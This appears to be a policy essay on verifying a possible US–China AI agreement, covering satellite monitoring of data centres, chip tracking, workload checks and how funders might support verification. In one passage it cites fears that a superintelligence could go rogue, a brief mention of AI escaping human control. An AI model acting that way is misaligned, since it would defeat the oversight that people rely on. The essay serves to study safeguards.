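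Researchers who have designed checks for AI agreements give public sources a supporting role. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no large-scale computing it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which might do the whole job if it worked fully:

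- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues leave satellite images and open-source information off this list and put them among 15 supplementary methods, which either cover too little or can clearly be evaded. These two sources could still direct inspectors to a suspicious site and make cheating riskier. For example, a country that hid a data centre under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and an employee might reveal the project.

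The verification layers that need chips or devices are not ready, and Baker and colleagues say cheaters could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. Public sources are already available, so they might matter more in the early years of an agreement than their place in the plan suggests.

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips and rely less on searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so monitors could track the chips from the factory. Inspectors would count the chips already in data centres and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Later chips might reply to signals from servers around the world, which would let monitors check their location, since the delay in each reply limits how far away a chip can be. They would still watch data centres,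 but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

Inspections also involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors inside a data centre might see valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues mention a remedy from Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which is to use volunteer auditors who are kept physically isolated. This could give a government detailed answers about an AI model while preventing the auditors from leaking what they learn. Outside monitoring exposes fewer secrets but can't provide those answers.

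An agreement's requirements can go far beyond what satellite images can show. A draft treaty from November 2025, written by Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty would cap the computation used in a training run and rely on tracking chips and checking their use. Countries would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, so outside observers would have almost no chance of finding an illegal cluster from its cooling equipment.

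### Which facts could serve as a baseline

Negotiators could use some public estimates as starting figures, while others are too uncertain or depend on information that only the owner has.

| Question | What outsiders can establish | What cooperation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large sites, and how far has construction got? | Good evidence once analysts have a lead | Sites that nobody has reported |
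| How much power can a site use? | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Exact figures from the owner or power company |
| How much compute does it hold? | A rough range, if they can infer the chips | The number and type of chips |
| How much compute does a country have? | A very wide range for China | Declarations, and records of chip sales |
| What are the chips doing? | Rarely more than reports from insiders | Checks inside the data centre |
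| How good are the algorithms? | Only what developers publish or leak | Interviews and access to research |

The locations and power capacities of large sites are the best candidates for a baseline. Either government could check them with its own satellites, and neither would have to reveal what its companies were training. But a limit on power would need a wide margin for error. If an agreement allowed each site 1,000 MW of IT power, an estimate of 1,100 MW would be weak evidence of a violation. Even an estimate of 1,400 MW would leave about a one in ten chance that the site was within the limit, if Epoch's errors are equally likely in either direction.

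A limit on compute would require declarations, and public estimates could help test them. If a country declared 40,000 modern Nvidia chips at a site with 400 MW of cooling, the other side could point out that the cooling could support about 200,000. The owner might reply that it had built the cooling early, for chips it had not yet bought. Someone would have to go inside and count the chips to find out whether that was true.

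## Would open-source monitoring help or hinder an AI agreement between governments?

Open-source monitoring would probably make an AI agreement slightly easier to reach, mainly by giving both governments a list of large data centres to start from. It would help less with checking compliance afterwards, because many of the limits now proposed concern what the chips are doing. There is also little to check yet, because by early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it.

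### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026 and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

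On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries' AI dialogue was under way. Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

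Vice-President JD Vance has given one reason for American reluctance to go further. An interviewer asked him whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him as saying he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

American analysts disagree about what the dialogue is for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two of them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control but thinks the talks could set up a way to manage crises. McGuire's limits would need a lot of outside monitoring, whereas crisis management would need little.

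Britain wants a wider agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
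- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. None of the Compact's four guardrails caps computing power, so counting data centres would add little to the agreement as it stands. Experts checking how a developer manages risk would need to see the developer's own evidence.

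In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Most arguments about monitoring concern an international agreement of this kind.

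### How a public count could help

Two governments could use a published list of large data centres as a shared starting count and discuss it without revealing how much their own satellites can detect. American and Soviet negotiators had no such shared evidence during the SALT talks.

But an accurate count could also make the negotiation harder. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a freeze at present levels would preserve that gap. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union faced a similar prospect when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964. Negotiators could avoid this problem by agreeing on something other than totals, such as advance notice of large training runs. The list would still be useful, because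 it would show which sites could carry out those runs.

A count might also discourage worst-case planning. Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, argue that the more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to dismiss the worst possibilities. Public estimates of China's AI compute differ by a factor of five, and a cautious American planner would probably prepare for the highest figure. If analysts could show that the true figure was near the bottom of the range, the planner would have less reason to hurry.

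However, the fears that Panda and McKeon describe are mostly that a rival will cross some important threshold first, or that a superintelligence will go rogue. Better algorithms could bring either closer without any new buildings. Counting buildings would therefore reduce only part of the uncertainty that drives worst-case planning, and perhaps not the largest part.

Public evidence could also help inspectors decide where to go. Suppose a country declares 60 large sites and outside analysts have found 63. The other side can ask about the three undeclared sites before it asks to enter any building, and there may be an innocent explanation. A government trying to cheat would probably use small sites that analysts would miss, but this would make the cheating slower and more expensive.

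### How it could get in the way

Better monitoring can deter cheating, but it can also prevent a deal by making it more attractive for the watching state to act alone. For example, American officials might feel safe enough without an agreement if they can see that the United States has far more compute than China. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leading state has little incentive to join even a scheme that only gives each side warning of the other's plans.

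The best reply is that counting a rival's data centres can't show whether its companies have stopped training, which is what the leading country most needs to know. Vance, for example, worried that China would carry on during an American pause. Being ahead also doesn't protect the United States from losing control of its own AI. Parrack argues that the compute gap is what makes pacing feasible, because the American lead in compute is worth several years and the lead in research only a few months. That is a reasonable argument, but American leaders would have to be willing to give up some of their research lead for the sake of caution.

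Outside monitoring also works better on open societies, and far more is publicly known about data centres in the United States than in China. China could therefore check American compliance fairly easily, while the United States would have to ask for more access in return. Critics in both capitals could call the deal one-sided, in Washington because China would know more, and in Beijing because China would have to admit more inspectors.

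Governments can narrow this gap in ways that independent analysts cannot. The United States has intelligence agencies, and Chinese regulators already collect a lot of information. Over the past four years, China has introduced mandatory registration and testing of AI models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The resulting records cover models rather than data centres, but they suggest that Beijing could produce detailed declarations.

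The third problem is that people can use a published gap in compute to argue for almost any policy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute. An American hawk could argue from this that export controls on chips are working and should be tightened. If the next estimate were 30 per cent, the same person could argue that the United States must build faster.

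Still, published estimates probably follow these policies more than they cause them. The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, three years before Epoch launched its database. Estimates with honest error ranges may even restrain the debate a little, since politicians can otherwise choose whatever number suits them. But this works only if people quote the ranges, which headlines usually omit.

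### How monitoring, secrecy and doubt feed each other

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that an improvement in one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He considers a fairly modest agreement, in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. The problem develops in a loop:

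1. To check the declarations, monitors want records of how chips are used. The same records could reveal how quickly a laboratory works, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.
2. The monitored country fears this and restricts the data.
3. With less data, the other side is less sure that the country is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter verification.
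5. Stricter verification requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear of spying.

Daley's example of the fourth step comes from the nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and whether the cheating country left other traces. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and said that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what would happen to a country that was caught. Seismology could narrow this disagreement but couldn't settle how much risk to accept.

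Open-source monitoring can strengthen the loop, because public data make confidential data more revealing. Suppose a device at Horinger reported only that the whole site had spent 60 days on one training run. On its own this reveals little. But a rival could combine it with Epoch's public estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the total number of operations would be

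$$81{,}000 \times (1.979\times10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times 60 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.3\times10^{26}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The rival would now have a good clue to how capable the new model might be. China would have reason to think of this before it agreed to the device.

The loop is plausible but not inevitable. In the test-ban talks, better methods of detecting tests helped Washington accept fewer inspections. The talks on a full ban still failed, which fits Daley's broader point that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

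### Testing before positions harden

Daley wants the two countries to test verification methods together before either commits to a negotiating position. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what a method detects, what it leaks, and how quickly it gives warning. Speed matters because a check that finds a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model comes too late.

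The tests would also have to satisfy people who distrust them. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who is paying, and have others repeat the work. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret and publish only the conclusions and their uncertainty. The monitored country should also be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept. He calls this filterability, and admits that nobody knows whether it is achievable against a hostile state.

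Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismic work took two decades. AI is changing too fast for that, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. This seems the most useful part of his argument, because anyone demanding more access would then have to base the demand on a test result. But a government that wanted to block an agreement could still refuse to accept the panel.

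Panda and McKeon also recommend preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They expect domestic and international politics to be the main obstacle for AI, as they were for nuclear weapons. They propose an expert verification exchange and more discussion between nuclear and AI specialists. For example, they point out that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check each other's promises. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would be closer to an arms control treaty.

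*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team with both Chinese and Western members, discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, and how to carry out research on verification that both countries trust.

### A plan for watching from outside and inside

In August 2026, IFP recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute, while a new consortium develops checks that need the other side's cooperation.

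It gives two reasons for the first part. The first is that checks inside declared data centres are of little use if a country also has large undeclared ones. The second is that governments may want an agreement before those checks are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the monitoring. They would use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. IFP compares this to how American intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

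Governments can't check each other's secret intelligence, so open-source analysts could supply evidence that governments can show one another, such as the location of an undeclared site.

IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find out where Chinese companies are evading American export controls, and it recommends tightening those controls. The same information would serve both an agreement and a policy meant to keep China behind. This gives China a reason to hide its chips even if it wants an agreement. Washington could promise to keep the two uses separate, but Beijing would have no way to check that.

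The cooperative half of the plan starts with few specialists. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The consortium would bring together companies, philanthropists and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI. It would buy hardware for experiments. One server rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

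The consortium would also run a contest. Each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This would test verification against people trying to defeat it, which most laboratory experiments don't do very well.

### Why checks inside the data centre may matter more

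Much of what governments might want to limit happens inside buildings that would look the same from outside whether or not a company complied. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check it, and then shift some of it away from making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. The idle share stays at 7 per cent, so the company's data centres would probably use about as much power as before. A satellite would have almost no chance of detecting the change, or a lie about it.

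Outsiders could check a complete shutdown much more easily. Servers produce no heat when they are off, and at many sites satellites could show that the cooling had stopped. But a shutdown would also end services that people and businesses already use, which would make it one of the most disruptive agreements to keep.

IFP warns that without better verification, pacing AI could become "a euphemism for pausing it". David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, makes the same point in practical terms. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres, and workload checks would let them switch back on. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that chips only run approved models from the harder task of checking how much training they do. Each would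 allow more activity to continue:

| Checks available | What an agreement could safely allow |
|---|---|
| Outside monitoring only | Very little, because large sites would have to close |
| Proof that chips only run approved models | Existing AI keeps serving users, but training stops |
| Proof that training stays within a limit | Existing AI and some training continue |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for new technology, because inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware would make it extremely hard to hide a forbidden training run. This may well be right about detection. The disagreement is mainly about whether the United States and China would let foreign inspectors stay in their most valuable laboratories. Simple methods might be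 enough if they would, but otherwise the two governments need checks that reveal less.

Researchers are making progress on such checks. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. The method could show that a chip was running an approved model when it produced that response, but it would not by itself show what the company's other chips were doing.

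*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a simpler idea, measuring the electric current flowing into a chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or answering queries, then trained software on the permitted activities alone so that it would flag anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated forbidden training with permitted work, the software caught all 188 attempts, with a typical delay of three seconds.

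The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, watching 1,000 chips separately would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Monitors would need to combine the signals from many chips or follow up alarms with a second kind of check.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal and may then miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Someone both governments trust would have to be in the building while the recording is made.

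## When should AI safety funders pay for open-source monitoring?

Funders who want governments to reach an AI agreement should probably pay for open-source monitoring only where it has clear gaps, such as its limited coverage of China, and attach conditions to the money. One large foundation already pays for much of the work to find and measure data centres. Far fewer people work on the checks inside data centres that most proposed limits would need.

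### What a grant can buy

Satellite images are the most obvious expense. The Federation of American Scientists' guide to tracking data centres puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. A group that wanted a new image of each of 100 sites every month would need 1,200 images a year, which would cost $600,000 at $500 each and $3.6 million at $3,000 each. It could save a lot by checking free, coarser images for changes and buying a sharp image only when it found one.

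Analysts are expensive too. Epoch AI spent about $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). That is roughly $240,000 per person with all other costs included, though many of the staff work on things other than data centres.

Written methods cost much less, and others can reuse them. A research fellowship paid for the Federation's guide, which lists the visible features of a data centre and the image resolution needed to see each one. A funder could pay for a similar guide to thermal images, which show heat and might help analysts tell whether a finished site is running. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched a thermal sensor with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the guide's author expects to be sharp enough for this work.

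### Who pays now

Philanthropy pays for the main public database, and nearly all of the money comes from one foundation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $2.74 million grant in March 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, for a public data centre tracker. In October Coefficient gave Epoch another $22.7 million in general support, which may have to cover several years and many other projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $650,000 over the year. Coefficient supplied about 98 per cent of the large donations that Epoch lists for 2026.

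The tracker grant seems to have achieved a lot. In January 2026 Epoch AI said it would need larger donations to extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries. The grant came two months later, and by September the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch. By December Epoch had added at least ten more sites, but its estimated share had risen by only two percentage points. The estimates are too rough to prove that progress has slowed, but a slowdown would make sense because researchers find the biggest and best-publicised sites first.

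A new donor also has to ask whether Epoch needs the money. In January it was trying to raise $3 million and thought it could make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient's October grant is larger than the two combined. Another general donation would probably do little for monitoring, but a grant for work Epoch doesn't do, or for a second group to check its estimates, might do more.

A second group would also help with trust. Epoch does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses all this, doesn't advocate policies, and seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes. I see little reason to think these ties make its estimates less accurate, but a government that disliked the estimates could use the ties as an excuse to reject them.

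### Would companies or governments pay anyway?

Companies already buy this kind of information. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a data centre as large as the one in Abilene costs about $31 billion, so investors have good reason to pay for forecasts of what others are building. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centres for its *Datacenter Industry Model*, using property records, satellite images and other public information. That is about fifty times as many as Epoch covers, though many are probably not AI sites. The customers include cloud companies, chip makers and large investors. According to SemiAnalysis, they receive a spreadsheet, a year of quarterly updates and forecasts to 2032.

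Governments will also pay for monitoring, but they will keep most of what they learn secret. Even if American intelligence agencies monitor foreign compute, as IFP recommends, negotiators will have little evidence they can show China.

Somebody will watch the large data centres whether or not philanthropists pay. Philanthropists can make the evidence public and the methods open to checking, which investors and intelligence agencies have little reason to do. If a commercial firm agreed, a funder might get more public data by paying it to release its older figures than by starting another database.

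### Having AI do the analysis

AI could make analysing public sources much cheaper. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a system that would let users click on any reported action or statement and get a short report on the likely motives behind it. The system would work in three steps:

1. It keeps a database of facts and hypotheses about people and organisations.
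2. When a news story appears, it compares the story with the database and draws new inferences.
3. It sends the user the most important points, and the user can ask further questions.

Forethought suggests starting with one subject, such as geopolitics or advanced technology, and recruiting experts to advise.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal named after anti-money-laundering checks, describes a similar system that could look for data centres by combining company registers, customs records, building permits, job advertisements, and figures on electricity and water use. Its author calls the idea very raw and took the list of data sources from a chatbot. But people the author knows in Ukraine have already built a small tool that connects an AI model to the government's procurement website to help estimate how much compute the country has.

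These systems would be most valuable for finding the smaller sites that analysts miss, but they would probably also make most of their mistakes there. For example, a company that orders cooling equipment and hires electricians might be building a frozen food warehouse rather than a data center. The Federation's guide describes automatic detection from satellite images as mostly conceptual so far, because the software would need many images to learn from. SemiAnalysis uses image software to speed up its measurements of known sites, which is easier than finding new ones.

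Forethought also points out that this kind of analysis would be most useful where the important information is private, and that people who know software is reading everything they publish will choose more carefully what to reveal. It adds that the software may present a guess as a finding. Forethought's best guess is that the benefits would outweigh these problems, but it isn't confident.

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, consider how to govern such systems. One of them has asked on Manifund, a website for public funding requests, for about two months of living expenses to revise the paper, write a memo proposing a research branch at an AI policy organisation, and draft a proposal for AI risk work at another institute. The applicant has no other outside funding and says the work could later use $100,000 to $300,000 or more for the research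 branch, or at least $1 million for a start-up.

A funder can infer little about what the work would achieve from those sums, which are only how much it could spend. The two-month grant would produce documents but no monitoring. Before paying for a research branch or a start-up, a funder could commission a cheap test. Developers would give the software only the public records that existed before Epoch listed a set of sites, then count how many of those sites it found and how many warehouses it reported by mistake. The sites would have to be recent, because older ones might be in an AI model's training data.

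### A break-even test

Simple arithmetic can show what a funder would have to believe for monitoring to be worthwhile. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that in 30 per cent of possible futures, governments would consider an AI agreement but missing facts block it. In those futures, monitoring raises the chance of a deal by 5 percentage points. In another 20 per cent, monitoring makes governments feel safe enough to skip talks, and it lowers the chance of a deal by 4 points. In the remaining half it makes no difference. The overall change, in percentage points, is

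$$0.30 \times 5 - 0.20 \times 4 = 0.7$$

On these numbers, monitoring helps slightly. It would do harm overall if the loss in the second group exceeded 7.5 points, because 20 per cent of 7.5 is 1.5, the whole gain from the first group.

Missing facts may well block a deal in fewer than 30 per cent of futures, because politics explains the timing of most past arms control agreements better than monitoring does. If the share were only 16 per cent, the net gain would be zero. But the 4-point loss may also be too high, since there is only weak evidence that outside monitoring makes governments give up agreements altogether.

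There is better evidence that governments accept outside monitoring in place of inspections. The test doesn't account for this because it gives every deal the same value. If monitoring also turned 2 points' worth of inspected deals into uninspected ones, each worth half as much, the loss would be equivalent to 1 point, which is more than the gain of 0.7. For AI, an uninspected deal might be worth much less than half as much as an inspected one, because outsiders can't see what the chips are doing.

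The funder should also consider how much of the monitoring others would have paid for without the grant. If they would have paid for nine-tenths of it, the grant accounts for only 0.07 points. Other funding reduces the grant's good and bad effects by the same proportion, so it can't make a helpful grant harmful, but it can make the grant poor value.

### If there is never an agreement

Open-source monitoring has uses even without a treaty. The KIRA Center, a German policy group, relied heavily on an earlier Epoch database for a report comparing Germany's compute with the rest of the world's. That report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Publications from the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency have also cited Epoch's work. However, Epoch chose these examples, and a citation doesn't show that anyone changed a decision. The aerial photographs of xAI's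 turbines in Memphis are a more convincing example, because the company then began removing the extra turbines.

If a funder thought these uses were worth as much as another 0.5 points in the test, the break-even loss would rise from 7.5 to 10 points. But misuse could cancel this benefit. Forethought worries that its tools could help people scheme at the expense of others, and that those who can afford the most computing would gain the most. A detailed map of power and cooling equipment might also help a saboteur. The added risk is small for a site like Abilene, which is already in the news, and larger for a site that analysts discovered themselves.

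### What else the money could buy

Research on verification hardware can cost far more than satellite monitoring because test clusters are expensive. A smaller funder could instead offer prizes and pay only for a solution that worked. IFP suggests prizes for well-defined problems, such as working out from limited measurements what kind of work a data centre is doing.

Workload checks deserve particular attention because they directly check what satellites can't detect. IFP's list includes two ideas, neither of which is ready to use. One is to automatically rerun a small sample of a data centre's work and see whether the results match what the operator declared. The other is to let a trusted AI system examine sensitive records, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then erase its memory.

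Only about 50 people work on technical AI verification, so a modest grant could make a real difference. Adding five people would enlarge the field by a tenth. At Epoch's average cost per person, they would cost about $1.2 million a year excluding hardware, less than half of the tracker grant. However, people with the right skills may be hard to find. IFP also thinks that a consortium funded only by philanthropists would struggle without the US government, which could bring the leading companies together and tell researchers what an agreement would need to verify.

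Expert dialogue is much cheaper. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The tracker money would have covered twelve years of grants at the average of those two amounts, though the dialogues may also have other donors. Dialogue could help even where politics is the main obstacle, but its effects are very hard to measure, and even if the scientists agree, they can't commit their governments.

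Private funders can pay for some of the preparation for diplomacy, though they can't conduct it themselves. IFP wants the official American–Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, and officials would need methods that were already tested. Joint technical tests could supply these and bring specialists from the two countries together.

The break-even test gives a rough way to compare these grants. If $2.74 million of monitoring produced the whole gain of 0.7 points, each point would cost about $3.9 million. A $300,000 grant for dialogue would be equally good value if it added 0.08 points. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the funder has to judge whether a lack of facts, checks or political interest is most likely to prevent a deal.

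### Conditions worth attaching

The harm in the test depends partly on how the monitoring group works. If good conditions cut the loss in the second group from 4 points to 2, the net gain would rise from 0.7 to 1.1.

The group should publish its methods and errors. Epoch is a good model because it publishes its formulas, its error ranges and some of its mistakes. Groups that use AI to search public records should also publish their false alarms and the kinds of questions their software answers badly.

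A funded group should also keep an archive of the images it buys. Epoch gets most of its high-resolution images through a marketplace called SkyWatch, from suppliers that include Europe's Airbus and the American company Vantor, formerly Maxar. The American restrictions of 2026 showed how quickly a supplier can stop providing images. A grant could require the group to use suppliers and store copies in more than one country, with licences that let other analysts examine the images. The group could publish a hash of each image on the day it arrives, so that others could later confirm that nobody had changed the file.

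Equal coverage should mean similar accuracy for each country, not an equal number of sites, because the United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch already helps by including smaller sites abroad than in the United States. A funder could ask for separate estimates of how much American and Chinese compute the database covers, each with an error range. The funder should expect to pay more per site in China, where researchers often can't rely on public permits.

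American and Chinese analysts should both take part where it is safe. The seismologists who prepared the test ban had their governments' permission, but a Chinese analyst who published findings about a Chinese data centre might get into serious trouble. Chinese specialists could instead review the methods and apply them to American sites, while analysts from other countries checked Chinese sites. This would fall well short of the shared seismic work, but it would at least show whether people with different loyalties reach the same numbers.

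The group needs rules for handling sensitive findings before it makes any. Publishing can show a site's owner what to hide, as it apparently did at Yongbyon. The rules could give owners a chance to correct mistakes, set a fixed delay before publication, and let an outside reviewer decide whether to withhold exact locations. The same rules should apply to sites in Texas and Inner Mongolia, or China will reasonably see the project as an arm of American intelligence.

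Finally, every published estimate should come with a sentence on what can be checked only under an agreement, such as how many chips a facility holds and whether they are training a new model. A similar explanation helped remove the crowding out in the carbon tax experiments. Government officials may respond differently, but adding the sentence takes very little effort.

All of this takes staff time. A student who needs $5,000 for satellite images shouldn't have to set up a review panel first.

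### Fund now, fund with conditions, or fund something else

There are two reasons to fund monitoring now: companies still build openly, which a strict agreement might change, and some evidence is visible only during construction. But according to the Federation's guide, older images are easier to obtain than new ones, so analysts could buy some of this evidence later. Waiting is riskiest where nobody has ordered a sharp image during construction, or where a permit or company web page might disappear. A funder could reasonably spend a few hundred thousand dollars this year, which could cover many such cases.

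I think funders should attach conditions to a larger programme rather than fund it now and hope for good practice. A funder could first pay for monitoring of ten Chinese sites, have a second group make independent estimates for the same sites, and continue only if the two groups' results were reasonably close. This would also test how well Epoch's methods work in a country with less public information.

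Most of a budget of several million dollars would be better spent on something other than open-source monitoring. Investors will keep paying people to count data centres, and Epoch has just received a large grant, while the checks that would let an agreement limit training without shutting data centres down are still unfinished. This recommendation would change if the United States and China seemed likely to negotiate limits within a year or so, because the checks would probably not be ready in time and the two governments would have to rely much more on what they could see from outside.
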